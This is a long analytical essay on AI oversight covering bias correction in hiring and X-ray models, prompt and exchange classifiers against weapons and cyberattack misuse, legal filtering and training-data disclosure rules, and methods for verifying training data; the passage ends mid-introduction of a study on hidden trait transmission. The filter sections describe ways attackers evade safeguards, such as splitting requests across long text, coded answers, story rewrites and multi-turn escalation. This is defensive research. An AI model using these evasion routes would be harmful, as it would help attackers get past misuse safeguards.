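The drop in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, varied by model. Mistral Small lost 0.1 percentage points, Gemma-2 lost 0.5, and the larger Gemma-3 lost 1.1. The smaller Gemma-3 lost 3.7, falling from 73.2 to 69.5 percent. An employer might accept that loss in a model that only screens résumés, but less readily in one that does many other jobs.

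This experiment is better evidence of use than a probe because it changes activity in the model that makes the decisions, without retraining it afterward. If moving activations along one direction removes most of a gap, the decisions depended on something in that direction. That matches both parts of Datta and colleagues' definition of a proxy, which requires association with the characteristic and influence on the output.

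Unlike discrimination-free pricing, the correction requires no records of real people's race, because the invented scenarios already indicated each person's race and gender.

### Objections to the correction

Howard and Georgetown may differ in more than race, including prestige, typical subjects and the kinds of jobs their graduates take, and the models might have responded to any of these. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this but reply that a direction based only on race in unrelated scenarios removed much of the college effect, which would be odd if the effect came from prestige. Their reply is persuasive but not conclusive, because a direction that separates Black from White people in a model may also represent whatever the model associates with race, including social class.

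Another worry is that a trait erased along one direction may survive in others, as happened in the X-ray studies. After Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to one of their models, a linear probe's AUC for race fell from 0.80 to 0.54, close to chance. A probe with one hidden layer still reached 0.67 for race and 0.994 for sex. Kim and colleagues found the same after linear removal, with AUCs of 0.91 for race and 0.97 for sex.

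As in the two-input example, equalizing the groups' averages doesn't help if a combination of numbers still identifies the group. A later layer of a network can compute such combinations. Karvonen and Marks reduce the risk by repeating the correction at every layer, but they don't test how much information about the group a more flexible probe could still recover.

How much the leftover information matters depends on the goal. If the aim is to stop a particular model from discriminating in a particular task, success means smaller gaps between groups in its decisions. But the linear test is misleading if a company wants to certify that its model no longer contains information about race or sex, because a model can pass the test while a slightly larger probe recovers sex almost perfectly. Anyone who trains the model further could put that information back to use.

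It is also unclear how widely the correction works. Karvonen and Marks studied only Black and White, male and female applicants, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. They cite an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan to erase race from two smaller language models. That attempt cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt format changed.

### Inspecting features as a third kind of oversight

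Regulators could check a model's internal features in addition to using input rules and output tests, mainly because this might reveal problems that an output test did not trigger. The models in the résumé study looked fair until the researchers added a company description, and no inspector can try every description an employer might write.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction in the activations of each of three small open models that separated statements by experts from statements by beginners. Moving activations along this direction changed the models' decisions. In the smallest model, moving them one way raised the share of applicants it would hire from about 50 to 75 percent, and moving them the other way lowered it to 25 percent. Changing only the name on a résumé shifted its position along this direction, depending on the race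 and gender the name suggested, but the models hired the groups at similar rates.

The authors conclude that tests of behavior can miss bias. Their result is a reason to test such a model more widely, but it is not evidence that anyone was harmed, because the applicants were treated alike. The label "expertise" is also doubtful for one of the models, Llama-3-8B, where rejected applicants often scored higher on it than accepted ones. A regulator would most need to know whether the internal differences predict unfair decisions in some other setting, and the study does not test this.

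A ban on encoding protected characteristics would be a mistake. Race can be recovered even from a network with random weights, so the ban would cover practically every model that processes X-rays, including those that don't use race. Banning every input that correlates with a protected characteristic is the same mistake. Inspectors should instead look for features that track the characteristic and change the model's output when altered.

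Inspection can also help find shortcuts that rely on features no list of protected characteristics would include. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a set of tools for finding shortcuts in medical-image models, gives the example of models that recognize a collapsed lung by the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. Such a model would do well on patients already being treated but could miss those who still need treatment.

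Each question about a trait requires a different degree of access to the model.

| Question | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Is the trait predictable from the input? | Sample inputs labeled with the trait |
| Does the model encode it? | The same, plus the model's internal activity |
| Does the model use it? | The ability to change that activity and rerun the model |
| Do decisions change when only the trait changes? | Matched pairs of inputs and the model's answers |

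Anyone who can submit inputs can answer the last question, and Arcuschin and colleagues tested commercial models this way without seeing inside them. Scans are harder to test because a patient's race in an X-ray can't be changed as easily as the name on a résumé. Inspectors of medical models therefore have more to gain from internal access. They also need patients' recorded race, which some public collections lack. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical datasets include it when possible.

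Developers of commercial language models control access to the weights. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they ran their correction only on open models. An employer that rents a model over the internet, or a hospital that buys finished software, can usually test the model but not correct it this way. To examine the model's internal activity, a regulator would have to obtain the weights or send inspectors to work on the developer's machines. Developers can already monitor this activity for signs of misuse, so some of the necessary tools exist, but the companies that the regulator would be inspecting control them.

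## Filters that screen prompts

A chatbot's input is text that combines the user's request, any attached documents and any attempt to disguise the request's purpose. An input filter has to classify that text before it reaches the model. A company can also install an output filter, which checks the model's answer before it reaches the user.

### From keyword lists to trained classifiers

The simplest input filter blocks any prompt that contains a word or phrase on a list. Anyone who reads the list can predict what it will block. But a list that contains "nerve gas" blocks a student's question about the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and it misses a dangerous request in a language or wording that its writers did not anticipate.

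A trained classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless prompts. It scores each new prompt for how likely it is to be harmful. The company blocks every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built a pair of such filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden kinds of content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted kinds were included to keep the filters from refusing everything close to a forbidden topic. A language model without safety training then wrote prompts and answers for each category.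 The researchers varied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known tricks for getting around safeguards, then trained language models on the results to act as classifiers.

People can read and amend the constitution, as they can a keyword list, but it does not determine exactly which prompts the filter blocks. The classifier learns its own features from the examples, so an inspector has to run it on a particular prompt to find out how it treats that prompt.

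The output classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it and stops the model if the score passes the threshold. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let the model continue briefly after the classifier had flagged the answer.

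The early version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked over 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, while the model without classifiers refused 14 percent of them. The improved version increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

### Rare harms and frequent false alarms

An increase of 0.38 points sounds small, but harmful prompts are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms can swamp the correct ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that users send 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It therefore catches 95 harmful prompts and flags about 5,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

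$$\frac{95}{95+5{,}000}\approx 1.9\%$$

Catching all 100 harmful prompts would raise the share of flagged prompts that are harmful to only 2 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent would leave about 500 wrong flags and raise the share to 16 percent. Developers therefore have good reason to work on false alarms even when a filter already catches most attacks.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes filters developed at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. In the scoring used to choose a threshold, a given rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks. False alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks counted less than half as much as missed attacks.

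Screening prompts puts most of the burden of false alarms on people who work in security. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, as a filter, it wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary harmless prompts and 14 percent of harmless questions that looked like attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. If errors are independent, someone who sends ten prompts has a 3 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the prompts are ordinary and a 78 percent chance if they look like attacks. A low average refusal rate can hide this difference.

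### What a prompt cannot show

A prompt does not reliably show who is asking. A bank's security team and a thief can ask the same question about the same weakness in the bank's software, and no filter can tell them apart from the words alone. The model's developer needs information about the user. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that advanced cybersecurity work would initially be available only to a group of testers, and that it would later expand defensive use by giving access through a program called Daybreak Blue.

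A filter that reads only the latest message also misses what came earlier in the conversation. Someone can begin with innocent questions and reach a harmful request in steps, none of which looks alarming on its own. Reading the whole conversation does not fully solve the problem. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and 13.5 percent of attacks that developed over several turns.

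The prompt also does not show how the model will interpret it. The filter scores a prompt using its own learned features, while the model answers using different ones. If the model can work out a request that the filter does not recognize, the prompt passes and the model may comply. The model has then recovered a request the filter was supposed to keep out, much as a lending model can recover a characteristic that the rule removed from its inputs.

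Kramár and colleagues measured something close to this gap. They had a language model rewrite attack prompts as stories, then checked automatically that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent of these stories, and a smaller model, Flash Lite, missed 42 percent. A stronger model is not automatically a better filter, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more capable than Flash, missed 34 percent, though it also raised fewer false alarms than Flash on harmless security questions.

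### A theorem about weak filters

The gap matters most when the filter is much weaker than the model, because the model can then work out far more from a prompt than the filter can. Companies have a financial incentive to use weak filters. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some language models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They consider this difference in speed realistic. A company with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place, but would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

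The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that such models exist, but it does not show that any commercial model is one of them or how often filters fail on the prompts people actually send. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in contrived ways, but reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have later caused real losses. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That precedent is a reason not to treat prompt filters as a guarantee, though it does little to show how much protection a particular filter gives.

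Output filters have more information than prompt filters, since they can read the answer as well as the prompt. But Ball and colleagues also identify a setting in which output filtering is intractable, even for a filter with more computing power than the model. The result matters when it is hard to tell from an answer whether it will do harm. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude clients with certain characteristics. Instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognize, so an output filter is more likely to catch them.

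Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems support this if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. A filter that sometimes fails can still help a developer who wants to make misuse rarer and harder.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic later moved away from separate filters for prompts and answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the older design again and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a request across a long, harmless-looking text to get it past the input filter. An attacker could also get the model to answer in code words, which got past the output filter because they looked harmless without the prompt. This resembles the earlier lending example, in which two inputs identify an applicant's group only in combination.

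Their replacement, the exchange classifier, first reads the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack the system. They counted a method as a serious workaround if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious workarounds in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The older rate would produce about four in 226,000 attempts, so the improvement could be partly luck.

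The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the pair of filters it replaced. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the larger, which decides whether to refuse. If the smaller classifier costs a third as much and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

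$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{10}\approx 0.43$$

of the cost of using the larger one every time. More efficient software and newer classifiers brought the total saving to a factor of 5.4. This arrangement also makes false alarms at the first stage less harmful, since they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two stages. The first identifies the topic, such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines the exchanges that need closer review. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

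### Monitoring the model's internal activity

Anthropic then replaced the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe is like those in the X-ray studies, but trained to estimate whether an exchange is harmful.

The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed those numbers to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate language model used as a classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

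A probe also uses features that the model computes, which can narrow the gap between what the filter detects in a prompt and how the model interprets it. In Anthropic's tests, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

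The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a separate classifier. It then decides by taking a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares all four designs, with compute scaled so that the older pair of filters uses 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious workarounds found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
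| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The final system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier alone.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs without a probe.

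The evidence on security favors filters that read the prompt and answer together, but it doesn't show which of the three newer designs is best. Testers found eight serious workarounds in 993,000 attempts against those three, less than half the rate for separate filters. The comparison is rough because the protected models, forbidden questions and rewards differed between tests. Experts outside the reward program used automated tools and substantial effort to find a method that worked across all the questions against the system with a small and a large classifier.

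Google has also deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues read internal activity from Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processed prompts, without examining its answers. Their best probes performed about as well overall as language models used as filters, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe was unsure, the researchers passed the prompt to Flash. Doing this for about 8 percent of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, although these estimates were very uncertain.

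A probe's design matters a lot when prompts are long. The researchers hid short harmful requests in huge collections of code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of them. If 50 suspicious tokens score 1 and 500,000 ordinary ones score 0, the average is about 0.0001. The probe the researchers chose for further work uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, and it missed only 3 percent.

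The same probe did worse than Flash on some other attacks. It missed 26 percent of those that developed over several turns, about twice Flash's rate, and 42 percent of those rewritten as stories. A probe with access to the model's internal activity may therefore still miss information that the model represents. Like a separate classifier, a probe learns from examples and can fail on prompts unlike them. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

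A developer can combine probes with what it knows about users and its records of past conversations. A business that rents a model usually has to rely on separate filters and whatever monitoring the developer provides.

### Legal duties to filter prompts

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation that took effect on November 1, 2025, requires providers of public AI services to check what users type with "keywords, classification models, and other means". Providers must also set and announce rules for acting against users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material, for example by suspending their service.

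According to a reference appendix, a provider should prepare a library of at least 10,000 keywords for a safety assessment and update it at least once a week. The library should cover 17 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, and discriminating by ethnicity or sex. Each of the eight political and social risks should have at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine kinds of discrimination at least 100. These minimums total 2,500, so a provider has considerable freedom in choosing the rest.

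A provider could meet all these numbers with a keyword library that catches few harmful requests, because the numbers measure the library's size and how often the provider updates it. Keywords are especially bad at catching discrimination. The résumé experiments showed that a request to rank job applicants can lead to a discriminatory answer without containing any suspicious word.

The standard also tests the model's answers. At least 90 percent of a sample must be free of 31 listed risks, including the 17 that the keyword library covers. The other 14 include breaches of privacy, disclosure of trade secrets and seriously inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Many of these harms are hard to recognize from the prompt. The recommended test uses at least 2,000 questions, which the provider should update monthly.

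The standard also limits overblocking. Providers must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal material, and must answer all others. The appendix recommends testing models on at least 500 questions they should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system and history, gender, and health. A keyword filter that blocked every mention of a sensitive subject would wrongly block many of these questions.

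The standard's legal force is less clear than its wording suggests. Its catalog entry, under the official number *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes it as "recommended". But regulators can use it when they register AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, so those providers have a strong reason to comply. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described a 2024 forerunner as a supporting document for the security assessment under China's rules on generative AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the new standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so intensely.

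A requirement to install a filter also doesn't specify how good the filter must be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of misuse depends on both a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

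Anthropic already had misuse classifiers when it made that decision, so a law that required only the presence of a filter would have let the releases go ahead. A filter also has to be better when the model behind it is more capable, because a missed prompt can do more damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three models in the family, including the low-cost Luna, as having "High capability" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and the company adapts the safeguards to each model. Anthropic itself set the standard that its classifiers failed to meet. To apply such a standard to every company, a regulator would have to specify which attacks a filter must stop, how many harmless requests it may refuse, and who runs the tests.

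## What data-provenance rules require and can certify

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model might ask four questions about the X-rays used to train it:

1. Where did they come from?
2. Was the developer allowed to use them?
3. What do they contain?
4. What did the model learn from them?

People who talk about "knowing the data" often confuse where the data came from, what it contains, and what the model learned from it. A seller might prove to a hospital that every scan used to train a model came from one clinic and that every patient consented. But the scans of collapsed lungs might mostly show patients who already had a chest drain. The hospital would have to look at the scans to see that, and test the model to learn whether it recognizes the collapsed lung or the drain.

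### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The duty also covers free and open-source models. It has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires different levels of detail for different data sources.

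| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled | Crawler names and behavior, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content |
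| Users | Whether the provider trained on their data, and which services it came from |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise information about them |

The provider also reports the total amount of data in broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the amount of training text for two models in that range could differ by a factor of 10,000. The provider does not have to reveal how it mixed its sources. The Commission limits the detail to protect trade secrets, and adds that rightsholders who licensed their data already know about it.

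An illustrator with a small website would probably not find it in the summary, because small sites tend to be among the 90 percent of domain names the summary leaves out. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain.

EU copyright law lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining. The provider must describe how it respected those opt-outs and how it removed illegal material, but publishing these descriptions does not prove that it used every work lawfully.

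The Commission's AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The notice set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Office does not check whether specific works went into a model, so an omission could go unnoticed unless a rightsholder or an employee finds evidence of it.

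### California's twelve topics

California's training-data transparency act, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, and it covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies.

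*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, and when the developer collected them. The developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

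These answers can be true without showing whether the developer had permission to use each work. A developer that licensed one newspaper archive and scraped a million other copyrighted articles could report that it used licensed data and that its data included copyrighted works. A reader could not tell which works the license covered.

An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says legislators replaced this with a high-level summary partly because a developer's choice of datasets might be proprietary. The firm says a single summary of all the datasets arguably goes against the law's purpose.

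*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the training-data summaries published by OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary also uses broad groups. An artist cannot learn from either summary whether the company used a particular drawing.

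The act specifies no inspector and no penalty. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the act through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state Justice Department has requested money to do so.

xAI sued to block the act. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, the company argues that the act forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

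xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the act remains in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary suspension. The wider dispute makes it harder for California to demand more detail, since a summary precise enough to help an artist would also give xAI a stronger trade-secret argument.

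### China's limits on unlawful content

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which requires providers to filter prompts, also regulates training data. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must sample again after collection and exclude any source that exceeds the limit. A source can be a website's domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset.

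The forbidden content covers 29 of the 31 risks for which the standard also requires models' answers to be tested. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) is a translated draft of a companion standard. According to its introduction, "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

The limit applies to the proportion of unlawful content, so a website with 10 million pages passes even if 4 percent of them, or 400,000 pages, are unlawful, while a website with 100 pages fails if six are. Providers must therefore also filter all data before training. In the recommended assessment, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Automated tools check at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.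 If 2 percent of a billion documents were unlawful, 20 million of them would remain.

The standard also requires providers to have evidence of permission: licenses for open datasets, contracts for commercial data, records of users' authorization, and consent for personal information. Providers may not collect data from a website whose owner has forbidden crawling. To check this, the assessor examines 100 items that the provider collected itself. If 1 percent of all such items came from forbidden sites, a random sample of 100 would have about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them.

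Providers show most of these records to assessors but do not have to publish them. Under an earlier document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, providers carry out safety assessments and submit the reports when they register their services. Regulators and outside evaluators can refer to the current standard in their own checks. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* (2025) describes the final companion standard, which requires providers to attach details such as web addresses and dataset names to every data sample.

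| Rule | Origin | Permission | Content | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary | Main sources by category | Steps to respect opt-outs | General types, and steps to remove illegal material | Not covered |
| AB 2013 | Sources or owners | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | General types, and whether they include copyrighted or personal data | Not covered |
| China's standard | Records of sources | Licenses, contracts and consent | Samples checked for unlawful material | Not covered by the data rules, but a separate test checks the model's answers |

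### How much developers know about their data

A developer can report the origin and terms of its data only if it knows them. The Commission lets providers of older models leave out information that is missing or too burdensome to recover, as long as they explain why.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by a group of volunteer researchers, traced 1,858 public text datasets used to fine-tune language models, or train them further on selected examples. More than 70 percent of the licenses on the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licenses the researchers analyzed, 66 percent permitted a different category of use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The researchers cut the unspecified share from 72 to 30 percent by tracing datasets back to their authors, so much of the missing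 information existed but was left out when people repackaged the datasets.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024), a later audit of 3,916 datasets, compared each dataset's own license with the terms of the sources used to build it.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial license | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Datasets with no license or stated use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
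| Data with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Data with a permissive or missing license but a restricted source | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The last two rows measure the amount of data, in tokens or hours, instead of counting datasets. In text datasets, the hidden restriction often arises because another company's model generated some of the examples. OpenAI, for instance, forbids customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

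YouTube supplied 71 percent of the video data and 69 percent of the speech data. Uploaders may choose a permissive license, but YouTube's terms still forbid outside companies from crawling the site. A developer can therefore know exactly where a video came from and still be unsure whether using it is allowed. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether courts would enforce such terms, so their figures count stated restrictions and do not show how many developers broke the law.

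The audits also cover only public datasets, and companies may keep better or worse records of their private ones. Courts have begun to examine those records. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. At a hearing in September 2026, the judge called the idea that Meta had used no others "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

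### Verifying a claim about training data

Outsiders who can use a model only over the internet cannot verify claims about its training, as *ExclaveFL* (2024) points out, so they have to rely on the developer's reputation. An inspector with full access could repeat the training run on the declared data and compare the results. But that would take as much computation as the original run, and small hardware differences would prevent an exact match.

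*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure that requires less computation. The developer gives the inspector the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training.

The developer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data from a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one character in the dataset produces an entirely different order, so a dishonest developer cannot easily find another dataset that would have led to the same final model.

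The inspector then tests the checkpoints for signs of recent training. A model temporarily fits the documents it has just processed better than similar ones it has never processed. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unused documents}-\text{loss on } d$$

If the model's average loss on unused documents is 3.2 and its loss on *d* is 3.0, the score is 0.2. In an honestly reported run, the average score for a batch of documents peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them. Checkpoints made up by a developer do not show this pattern. The inspector can also retrain the model from one suspicious checkpoint to the next and see whether the weights come out nearly the same.

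Apart from the retraining, the new tests used about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, they detected invented checkpoints and stretches of training in which the developer had secretly skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data.

Undeclared additions are harder to find. An inspector cannot measure the score for a document that the developer has hidden. Retraining can reveal the addition, but only if the inspector retrains a stretch where the developer added data. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches between checkpoints. An inspector who retrains three at random has a 90 percent chance of including an altered one if the developer added data to nine of them, but only a 17 percent chance if the developer added data to one. A large addition also causes an unusual jump in the weights, which the inspector can use to choose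 where to look, but a modest addition may not cause such a jump.

Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer cannot fix the data those attempts produce in advance. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training. The inspector must also see the company's data, weights and code, which the company may be unwilling to share.

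Zero-knowledge proofs establish a statement without revealing the information behind it, so they could remove the need to share secrets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to a dataset by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The developer then proves that every batch came from that dataset and that every update followed the agreed procedure, within approved margins of approximation, and these proofs are combined into a single short one. The protocol covers only fine-tuning, so it does not establish what data the original model learned from. Even when a proof ties a model to a file labeled "licensed news archive", it cannot show that the label is true or the license valid.

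Rightsholders often need to know that a developer did not use their work, which is harder to prove than that it used some other dataset. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, illustrates the difficulty with a developer that trains first on its own scraped data and then on the trust's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a developer did not use particular data as an unsolved problem.

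### When using the data is the wrong

Consent, copyright and privacy are often exceptions to a premise of the argument against relying on input rules, that harm depends on what a model computes and does. If a patient refuses to let a company train on her X-ray and the company does so anyway, it has wronged her even if the model is accurate, treats everyone fairly and never reveals anything about her. A model trained only on other patients' scans might give the same answers, so an output test could not detect this, and she would need a record of the training data as evidence.

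Disclosure also helps people act on their rights. An author who doesn't know that a book was used cannot object or negotiate payment. The Knight Institute argues in a brief supporting disclosure that large technology companies control what the public knows about their systems, and that transparency laws let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (described in *xAI v. Bonta*, Knight Institute, 2026).

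Even a complete provenance record may not settle whether a use was wrong. In the United States, the fair-use exception to copyright depends partly on how a use affects the market for the original work, which can depend on what the model produces. A federal judge held that Meta's training on copyrighted material was fair use. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, 13 authors have asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings. To bring such a case, they would still need evidence of what Meta used.

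Training records can also help people worried about a model's behavior. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who finds texts on writing cyberattacks in the data knows to test the model for that ability. Not finding such texts is weaker evidence, since a model might learn the ability from ordinary programming manuals.

A statement about the data gives false assurance when someone treats it as evidence that the model is safe or fair. For example, in its model card for GPT-5, a language model released in 2025, OpenAI claims that its data processing includes "rigorous filtering" to "mitigate potential risks" and uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", as quoted in an updated version of *ExclaveFL*.

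Someone worried that OpenAI trained on their home address would want to know about such filtering, although "reduce" leaves open how much personal information remains. An employer choosing a model to screen résumés learns little from either claim. Removing names from the training data would not stop a model from responding to the name on a résumé, and researchers have found unwanted behavior in models trained on data that looked harmless. OpenAI's card also reports tests of the finished model, which are more relevant to the employer, but the employer would still need to test the model on résumés like the ones it will screen.

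## What models learn from data that looks clean

A developer can know where every document in a training set came from, read all of them, and still fail to predict how the trained model will behave. In several experiments, models acquired preferences, skills or harmful tendencies that nobody could see in their training data. In other experiments, researchers kept specialized knowledge out of a model by removing the documents that contained it. How well inspection works depends largely on what the inspector wants to keep out of the model.

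### A preference passed on through numbers

Companies often train one language model to imitate another's output, which engineers call distillation. They can filter that output first, to remove anything the new model should not learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, tested whether such filtering is enough:

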